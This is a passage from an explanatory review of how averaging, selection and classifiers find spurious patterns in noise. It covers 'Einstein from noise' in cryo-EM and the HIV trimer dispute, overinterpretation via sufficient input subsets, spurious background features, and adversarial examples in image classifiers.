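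Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analysed the procedure mathematically. For each noise image n_i, the software tries every possible shift, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. It finds the shift r_i at which the template best matches the noise, moves the noise back by that amount, and averages all M images:

$$\hat x = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{shift}_{-r_i}(n_i)$$

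Without the shifts, this average would approach zero. But each shift depends on the noise in that image and moves whatever happened to resemble the template into the same place. A 48-by-48-pixel image has 2,304 possible shifts. If their scores were independent, the best would average about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. That is not far below the 4.04 in the worked example, which required discarding all but 7 in 100,000 patches. In most photographs, neighbouring shifts give similar scores, so the best score is lower.

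The average resembles the template but is not an exact copy. Any image is a sum of regular wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. The positions of edges and contours depend mainly on the phases. *Einstein from Noise* proves that the phases of the average approach those of the template as the number of images, M, grows, with a mean squared error proportional to 1/M. The strengths generally remain different, so Einstein's outline appears in the right place but with altered contrast. For very large images, the strengths also approach the template's, apart from a common factor.

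Selection and alignment can occur in the same project, since the software picks patches and then aligns them. The starting point is a third source of bias. When Balanov and colleagues gave a classification program 500,000 patches of pure noise and 30 views of beta-galactosidase as its initial guesses, the class averages still resembled those views after 20 rounds. The resemblance seemed weaker than after selection by template, but with enough images even a weak bias becomes visible. Heymann (2015) says in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* that any map can be recovered from noise aligned to it, given enough images.

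### The dispute over an HIV protein

The question became a public controversy in 2013. Mao and colleagues had published two structures of the HIV trimer, the protein spike that the virus uses to enter cells. The first paper, *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), describes a cage-like structure around an empty space, at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (1.1 nanometres). The second reports a resolution of 6 ångströms.

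Van Heel (2013), in *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, objected that neither paper explained how the researchers had selected the particles, although both stressed that their method used no reference. A later stage that uses no reference can't remove bias introduced during picking. Van Heel demonstrated this bias on micrographs of random noise. Henderson (2013), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, also criticised the work and explained how selection by template can produce a plausible map from noise. He called this "Einstein from noise", which is one reason people often confuse it with the effect of alignment. Mao and colleagues published a reply defending their structures.

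Later evidence went against the central cavity. In November 2013, Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* described a disagreement over whether the structure had a central cavity or three helices, and reported that two further studies appeared to support the helices. According to NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, researchers then determined the structure in atomic detail by two independent methods, X-ray crystallography and cryo-EM. These results don't prove that the original images were pure noise, because a structure can be wrong for other reasons. But Van Heel's demonstration showed that noise could produce a trimer, which made the missing information about particle selection important.

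### Detectors that scan many windows, sizes and frames

An ordinary object detector may also search a very large number of windows, so false alarms add up as they did for the bar template, whether or not the windows overlap. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about a million positions for a small window. Searching all of them at ten sizes in each of ten video frames takes about 100 million comparisons.

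The table assumes noise scores follow the standard normal distribution. The second column uses the threshold of 3.8 from the worked example. The third column gives the threshold that would keep the expected number of false alarms at one, and the last shows how many real objects would pass that threshold if their scores averaged 5 with the same spread.

| Windows | False alarms at 3.8 | Threshold for one false alarm | Real objects found |
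|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 3.72 | 90% |
| 1 million | 72 | 4.75 | 60% |
| 100 million | 7,200 | 5.61 | 27% |
| 10 billion | 720,000 | 6.36 | 9% |

The threshold has to rise only slowly as the search grows, but raising it means missing many faint objects. The same thresholds would cause practically no misses among objects that score 20 on average. This is a major difference between cryo-EM and ordinary photography. Microscopists often have to use low thresholds because their signal is so weak, while a car in a daylight photograph usually stands out clearly from its background.

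Neighbouring windows share most of their pixels, so one chance match in the noise often pushes several of them above the threshold. The cryo-EM picker in Balanov and colleagues' experiments takes the highest-scoring position first and rejects any later pick that overlaps it. Object detectors commonly merge overlapping detections in a similar way, so the number of separate detections can be much lower than the number of windows above the threshold.

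Video frames are also only partly independent. Camera sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so each frame gives the detector a new chance of a false match. But a shadow that resembles a person stays in place and can trigger the detector in every frame. Those detections are not separate evidence, because they all come from the same shadow.

The exact numbers don't apply to a trained detector, because its scores on empty scenes may not follow a normal distribution. The rate of rare high scores depends on the tail of the distribution, where small departures from normality matter most. Real backgrounds also contain edges and textures that can resemble an object. Balanov and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for micrographs, where their noise models leave out the structure created by uneven ice, contamination and the edges of the carbon support.

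There is usually no averaging either. A detector that reports a face in one window doesn't combine that window with thousands of others, so a false alarm remains a weak match that happened to cross a threshold. But if the detector works like a single template and someone later averages thousands of its false alarms to check what it has found, the average will look like a face, so it can't confirm that any of the windows contained one.

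## Why do classifiers give confident answers on scraps of an image that mean nothing to people?

A search can also select pixels within a single photograph, keeping those that support a network's answer and blanking out the rest. The network may remain almost certain of its answer even when people see only scattered dots. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, called this overinterpretation, which they define as finding strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

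The pixels left in these scraps keep their original colours, whereas adversarial examples and fooling images contain evidence that someone added. Overinterpretation also differs from overfitting, which lowers accuracy on test images. Carter and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had included because they already suspected cancer. If the test photographs contain rulers for the same reason, such a classifier still does well on them.

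### How to find a sufficient input subset

The search method comes from an earlier paper, by Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), *What made you do this?* A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of pixels that satisfies

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here f_c is the network's confidence in category c, τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99, and x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked. Masking replaces a pixel with the average value over the data set. The procedure has four steps:

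1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal leaves the confidence highest.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, keeping a list of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ.

The third step continues to the end because confidence can fall below the threshold and then rise above it again as more pixels are removed. Trying every subset would take too long, so the result is only approximately minimal. Removing any single pixel from it would push the confidence below τ, but a smaller subset may exist elsewhere in the image. To find further subsets, one can mask the first and repeat the search on the remaining pixels.

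In the nine-pixel noise patch that scored 5.3 against the bar template, three pixels count against a bar. The search masks these first, which raises the score to 6.8, and then masks the pixels that support a bar, from weakest to strongest. To reach a threshold of 5, it restores three pixels, which contribute 2.2, 1.6 and 1.2. A third of the patch is therefore sufficient, and some subsets score higher than the whole patch because they leave out the evidence against a bar.

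For a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the search takes about 525,000 passes through the network. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion. Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask M, in which 1 marks a masked pixel and 0 a visible one:

$$\nabla_M f(x \odot (1 - M))$$

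The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The gradient estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence, so one calculation ranks all the pixels. The search masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, for about 900 steps per photograph. The resulting subsets always meet the threshold, but they may be larger than those from the full search.

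### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Carter and colleagues examined three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. When a network labelled a picture with at least 99 per cent confidence, it needed on average only 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the pixels, or about 25 pixels, to stay that confident. Calibrating the networks raised this average to 2.9 and 3.5 per cent for two of them. The third network's average rose to 8.3 per cent, but this was based on only the 23 pictures that still reached 99 per cent confidence.

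The researchers then kept only the best 5 per cent of each test picture, about 51 pixels. The networks classified these pixels almost as accurately as the full pictures, and their average confidence was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher. Judging from the nine-pixel patch, this may be because the search removes evidence against the answer as well as irrelevant pixels.

People did much worse. Four volunteers classified 100 pictures at each of three levels of masking. They were right 19.2 per cent of the time with 5 per cent of the pixels, 40.0 per cent with 30 per cent, and 68.2 per cent with 50 per cent. Random guessing among the ten categories would give 10 per cent, and people score about 94 per cent on full pictures. Carter and colleagues suggest that the volunteers beat chance on the smallest subsets by using colour, since blue may indicate the sky behind an aeroplane or a bird.

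On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 per cent of an image's pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1 per cent for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) to 40 per cent for "English foxhound". Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they consisted of sky.

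Across 1,000 photographs, the pixel subsets were concentrated near the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But their location also depends on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also favoured the edges, while the full search chose different pixels from the same pictures. For one network, the full search chose pixels along the bottom edge only because of how it broke ties. Pixels that are sufficient on their own may not be the ones the network relies on when given the whole photograph.

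The subsets transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5 per cent subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Another ResNet18, trained from different random starting weights, reached only 25.8 per cent on them, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2 and 27.5 per cent. Carter and colleagues conclude that the training data allow many different rules for telling the categories apart.

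They also examined a network trained to resist adversarial examples and found similarly sparse, meaningless-looking subsets. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it shows that such training doesn't prevent overinterpretation, but not whether the training reduces it. Researchers who study adversarial examples call predictive patterns that mean nothing to people "non-robust features".

### Are the subsets real signals?

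Carter and colleagues argue that their pixel subsets are real statistical patterns in the data because they help to classify new images, which a chance match with noise shouldn't do. To test this, they reduced every training picture to a small subset of its pixels, 5 per cent for the three CIFAR-10 networks and 10 per cent for the two ImageNet networks. They then trained new networks on these subsets alone and tested them on subsets of the test pictures. As a control, they repeated the experiment with pixels chosen at random.

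| Network | Full images | Chosen pixels | Random pixels | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

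The first three columns of results are for networks trained on full images. On CIFAR-10, new networks trained on only the chosen pixels did almost as well as networks trained on full images. The drop was larger on ImageNet, where the original ResNet50's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points when it was given only its chosen pixels.

One objection is that a picture with 95 per cent of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence on it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The random subsets partly answer this, because they are just as sparse and the original CIFAR-10 networks did no better than chance on them. Masking alone therefore doesn't lead to correct answers, but it could still make a network confident in wrong ones, since this control measures only accuracy.

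Another answer is to train a new network only on the remnants, which makes them ordinary inputs for that network. This can show that the remnants contain usable information, but not how the original network classifies a whole photograph. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on chosen pixels were right on only 21 to 42 per cent of full pictures, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may use different features from the originals.

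### Does the choice of pixels give away the answer?

A more serious objection is that the search selects pixels that support the network's answer, so the selection may reveal that answer even if the pixels would otherwise provide little evidence of the category. Researchers call this label leakage.

The effect can be strong even in white noise. For example, a template whose weights are all +1 or −1 can be used to score noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values that have a standard deviation of 1. The scores of whole images have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 32, but keeping only the 51 pixels that contribute most gives an average score of about 105. The same 51 pixels would typically score within about 15 of zero on an unrelated template. Anyone who knew the templates could therefore tell which one was used to select the pixels, even though the image was only noise.

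A new network trained on enough remnants of noise, each labelled with the category that guided the search, could also classify remnants of new noise images correctly. Success on new images therefore doesn't rule out chance matches, because the search can find new ones in every image.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* offers a formal test. The 2024 paper says that a selection method has no label leakage if knowing that the method chose a subset doesn't change the probability of the label:

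$$P(y \mid x_S) = P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the method chose } S)$$

In this equation, y is the label and x_S stands for the values of the chosen pixels. A search guided by the network's answer will usually fail this test, because the pixels it chooses are evidence of what the network answered. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a related result, that an explanation method using the predicted category can make that category appear more likely than it is. Such a method can leave out features that count against the prediction.

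The positions of the masked pixels can reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives an example in which a method masks the left or right side of an image, depending on where the object is. If the object's position differs between categories, a retrained network can infer the category from which side is masked. The paper also reports that popular explanation methods leak significant label information this way on real data.

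Its remedy, ROAD, fills the missing pixels by interpolation and adds noise, rather than using a fixed colour. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this makes the outline of the mask harder to detect. Leakage is still a concern, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a ROAD test for this reason.

Carter and colleagues guided the search with the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so that the search would not add information about the true label of a misclassified picture. But the predictions were right for 92 to 95 per cent of the test pictures, so revealing the prediction nearly always reveals the true label.

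Their results from training one design on another's pixels suggest that leakage did occur:

| Design that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

ResNet20 was more accurate with 5 per cent of the pixels, chosen by ResNet18, than with full pictures (94.9 against 92.5 per cent). When ResNet20 chose the pixels, all three designs reached 92.5 per cent. A new network's accuracy thus depended mostly on which network had chosen its pixels. One would expect this if the new networks were partly using the old network's choice of pixels as a clue to its answers. Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals that any of the designs can use.

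The random-subset control helps to separate the two explanations. A mask chosen independently of the image and its category can't leak the label, as *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out for its own masks. New CIFAR-10 networks trained on random pixels were right 50 to 54 per cent of the time, about five times chance. Even 51 scattered pixels therefore contain information about the category, and leakage can't explain all of the success.

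The control doesn't explain the further gain of about 40 percentage points from choosing the pixels. The search may have found more informative pixels, its choice of pixels may have revealed the network's answer, or both. Running the search on white noise and training a new network on the remaining pixels would directly measure how much the choice reveals, because noise contains no real signal to learn.

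On ImageNet, the choice of pixels mattered less. New Inception v3 networks reached 64.5 per cent accuracy with random pixels and 71.4 per cent with chosen ones. When the networks were allowed five guesses, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4 per cent against 83.7. These results are good evidence that sparse pixels carry a real signal, but they do not show that the signal is meaningless to people. A random tenth of a large photograph samples the whole scene evenly, and a person might still recognise it. The human test used only chosen pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures.

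### Ensembles and input dropout

Since people recognised more pictures when they saw more pixels, Carter and colleagues treat a larger sufficient subset as a sign of less overinterpretation. On CIFAR-10, correctly classified pictures had larger subsets on average than misclassified ones at every threshold they tested. This was true even though the networks were less confident on the misclassified pictures, which should have made those subsets larger. The researchers suggest that errors often depend on small, spurious patterns.

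They tested two remedies. The first was an ensemble, which averages the logits of several separately trained networks. If a few pixels raise the logit of one network by 10 but don't affect the other four, the average rises by only 2. A sufficient subset must therefore usually contain evidence that several networks respond to, and the ensembles did need larger subsets. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks was also slightly more accurate than a single one, at 96.1 per cent compared with 95.2 per cent.

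The second remedy, input dropout, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing, so a network can no longer depend on a few particular pixels. It also enlarged the subsets. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, while accuracy on pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions rose by about 5 to 6 points.

Both remedies reduced the problem without eliminating it, and Carter and colleagues think better training data is also needed. Subset size is only an indirect measure of the problem. Input dropout trains the network on images with missing pixels, so the larger subsets may partly reflect a change in how it handles masking.

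### Tests on newer architectures

The main experiments on overinterpretation used older convolutional networks, with a single example from a vision transformer. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for minimal pixel sets in 15 ImageNet networks, including newer and much larger ones. Their software, ReX, masks large blocks of the image and then smaller ones to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the label. It then restores pixels in order of importance until the original label returns.

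| Architecture | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA | 5–7% |
| ViT | 10–16% |
| ResNet | 13–14% |
| Inception | 23–25% |

The newest and largest networks needed the fewest pixels. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this may indicate overfitting, but also that a small pixel set may mean the network copes well with heavily masked images. The size of the set also depends on the method used to find it. For Inception v3, ReX needed 24 per cent of the image and the gradient search needed 9 per cent, even though ReX only had to keep the same label, while the gradient search had to reach 90 per cent confidence.

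The pixel sets of different architectures overlapped little. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlap between the best networks of each architecture was 0.14 to 0.30. This low overlap is consistent with the poor transfer between the older networks.

Misclassified images needed slightly larger subsets than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image area, which is the opposite of the other study's result. The two studies used different data, networks and criteria, so it is unclear which of these caused the reversal. A small subset is therefore not a generally reliable sign of an error.

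Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, tested whether a small share of an image's pixels is enough for a classifier, without leaving large blank areas. Their method gradually adjusts a mask to keep as few pixels as possible while preserving the network's output. When they kept the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD, two vision transformers still gave the target category average probabilities of 74.2 and 76.3 per cent. A few pixels can therefore be enough even when the rest of the image is filled in more plausibly, which partly answers the objection about unusual inputs.

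However, it is unclear whether these masks are cases of overinterpretation. Trędowicz and colleagues describe them as semantically meaningful, and many follow the object. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which ReX's pixel sets nearly always overlapped the object that people had outlined. Neither study measured whether people could recognise the category from the pixels alone. Both support the finding that a small part of an image can be enough for newer networks to classify it, but they don't show that this part is meaningless to people.

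### Background features that trigger a label

Some spurious evidence is easy for people to name. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, define a spurious feature as one that often appears with an object but isn't part of it, such as fingers with a plaster. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, they took five features that strongly influenced the category's score in a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Online workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and these came from 93 categories.

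They then added noise to either the object or the spurious region and measured how much accuracy fell. Across four standard networks, the effects were similar. For "drake" (a male duck), noise in a spurious region lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40 per cent, while noise on the bird lowered it by less than 5 per cent. This shows that networks use the background, but not that the background alone can produce the label.

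Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested this with real photographs that show the feature without the object. They call a feature harmful if it can trigger the label by itself. The networks labelled a bird feeder "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the networks still answered "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet category. A feeder was clearly visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird photographs in the training data.

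The photographs contained no masks, so neither objection to sufficient subsets applies. The evidence also makes sense to people, since anyone can see why a feeder might suggest a hummingbird. The classifier's mistake is to treat the feeder as proof that a hummingbird is there because the two often appear together.

To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues split each category's logit into components that capture the main ways its training images differ. People inspected these components and found 322 harmful features in 233 of the 1,000 categories. The researchers then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and measured how well networks separated these photographs from real examples of the category, using the AUROC, where 1 means perfect separation.

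The researchers also proposed a correction, SpuFix, which subtracts the positive contribution of each spurious component from the logit:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}$$

S_k is the set of spurious components for category k, and α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds to the logit. The correction needs no retraining.

| Network | First trained on a larger collection | AUROC | AUROC with SpuFix |
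|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | No | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | No | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | Yes | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Training on a larger collection helped, perhaps because it has separate categories for some of the features, such as bird feeders. SpuFix gave small further gains. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, except on the adversarially trained network, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

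The AUROC values are better for comparing networks than for estimating how often such errors occur. Neuhaus and colleagues included only photographs that at least two of four test networks had mislabelled, so ordinary photographs of bird feeders may trigger "hummingbird" less often than these did.

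## How are adversarial examples related to spurious detections?

An adversarial example is a photograph that someone has altered so slightly that people still see the original object, but the classifier reports something else. The reported category isn't in the image, so this is a spurious detection, as it is when a bird feeder in an unaltered photograph triggers the label "hummingbird". Some of the explanations for adversarial examples also apply to weak responses to noise.

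### The bounded perturbation

Let x be an image and δ the change that an attacker adds to it, called the perturbation. In the definition that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use, x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label, a person would not, and the perturbation stays within a bound:

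$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript p specifies how to measure the size of δ. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length of δ. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit on the largest change is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in brightness. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier should give.

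The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

L is the training loss for the correct label y, so a higher loss means less confidence in the right answer. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. If a value then differs from the original photograph by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. Apart from the projection, this is the same loop that produces fooling images.

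### Why a chosen change has more effect than a random one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that these attacks work because networks behave too much like linear classifiers. For a linear template w, a perturbation δ adds w · δ to the score. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each value goes up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where it is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

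A random perturbation of the same size per pixel raises or lowers each value by ε. The contributions mostly cancel, and if all the weights are of equal size, the score typically shifts by only εm√n. The adversarial perturbation therefore has √n times the effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. The ratio is smaller if the weights differ in size, at about 310 for normally distributed weights.

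The gap between chosen and random changes depends on the size of the image. In the nine-pixel bar template, moving each pixel by 0.5 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 6, while a typical random shift is 2.1, so random changes can produce a fair part of the largest increase. In the large image, even a tenth of the largest shift is 39 standard deviations from zero for random noise. Random noise therefore rarely has the effect of a chosen perturbation, although both may look equally faint.

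Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of digits altered by 0.25 per pixel. The perturbation had no connection with 3s or 7s that a person would recognise. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of digits altered within the same limit. Training it on digits with random changes of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2 per cent. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, lowered the rate to 17.9 per cent in a larger version of the network.

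The linear account isn't literally true of deep networks. It implies that a photograph and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region, where no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The score could still rise fairly steadily across many small regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of one digit along the attack direction, the logits changed almost linearly over a few long stretches, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

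### The same account applied to noise alone

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why classifiers give confident answers on noise. Linearity can make scores extreme far from the training data, as in the later ReLU theorem. To test this, they fed several classifiers noise with a standard deviation of 1 and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any category a probability above 50 per cent.

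| Classifier | Training images | Errors on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network, separate sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear classifier's errors show that spurious detections don't require depth. The radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from stored examples, made none. But MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and about two-thirds of the values in this noise fall outside that range. The error rates therefore apply to inputs more extreme than any valid image, and they don't contradict the low confidence of other networks on ordinary noise.

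In a further experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network by taking one gradient step from a random noise image towards a chosen CIFAR-10 category. The network assigned the image to that category with at least 50 per cent confidence in 75.3 per cent of attempts on average. The rate ranged from 24.7 per cent for "airplane" to 100 per cent for "frog" and "truck". The researchers could also train a network to make no errors on plain noise, but one gradient step from the noise still caused errors.

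### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

If a classifier sometimes fails when random noise covers a photograph, geometry implies that a much smaller, well-chosen change would also make it fail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked this out for a linear classifier, where the images with the wrong label fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let μ be the error rate on copies of a photograph with added normal noise of standard deviation σ. The distance to the nearest error is then

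$$d = \sigma\, Q^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Q⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1 per cent it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect how far away the noisy copies are, because noise over n values has a typical length of σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, that is 5.54. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer than the random changes that revealed it.

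Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most test images were close to the predicted line. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were typically 31.4 away. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The closest error may therefore not be among those found with random noise.

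For curved boundaries, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It implies that if the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σQ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the set of errors. The distance equals this maximum when the boundary is flat. Any network that misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies must therefore have an error within 2.33σ of at least half of them. The theorem concerns the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that an error lies close to the clean photograph.

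Ford and colleagues studied photographs with added noise, not noise alone, but the inequality holds for any set of inputs, including all the images on which a detector reports a bird. If the detector reports a bird on a share μ of pure noise images, at least half of all noise images lie within σQ⁻¹(μ) of an image that causes a false alarm. For the nine-pixel bar detector with a threshold of 9, the false-alarm rate is 1.7 per cent and the distance is 2.12, which is exactly the length of the change needed to raise a patch's score from the average of zero to 9.

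Even a tiny false-alarm rate therefore implies that many noise images are close to a false alarm. At a rate of one in a million, half of all noise images can be turned into false alarms by a change of 4.75σ or less. That is less than a tenth of the length of a noise image the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, which is about 55σ. A test on 10,000 noise images would probably find no false alarms at this rate. Nearby false alarms may explain why a single gradient step still fooled the network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to reject noise.

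Ford and colleagues also found that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to adversarial examples, and that adversarial training improved accuracy in noise. Several published defences that had only made the gradient harder to follow didn't improve accuracy in noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise, and its decision boundary didn't fit the linear model.

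Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial examples with ordinary test errors on an artificial task whose true category boundary they knew. With almost unlimited training data, the test errors were close to that boundary and were hard for people too. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce removed 90 per cent of them, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to adversarial examples, and errors on noisy images are a better one.

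### Predictive features that people do not use

These geometric arguments show why a small change can be enough, but they don't explain what the change contains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it contains real evidence for the wrong category, in patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

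$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can lower that agreement by 0.5 in every image. The average becomes −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong category. Such a feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use the feature just as it uses a visible ear or tail.

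In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every training picture until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and people would consider the whole collection mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In another, all pictures from the same category got the same wrong label, so anyone who learned from the visible objects would give wrong answers in the test.

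| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. In both studies, the new CIFAR-10 networks did far better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The perturbations therefore contained something that also helps to classify unaltered photographs. The kind of label leakage that complicates sufficient input subsets is less of a problem here, because the attack did not alter the test photographs.

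Several published replies narrowed the conclusion. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) shows that the perturbations can also carry a little of the robust features, which would help a new network when the labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the version with fixed wrong labels controls for this, because relying on robust features there would mostly lead the new network to wrong answers on the original test set. Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) reports that a network trained on unaltered but completely mislabelled images still did well on the original test set. Wallace considers the relabelling experiment a special case of learning from another model's errors. If so, the new network could be learning what the old one had learned, whether or not the perturbations contain a separate kind of feature.

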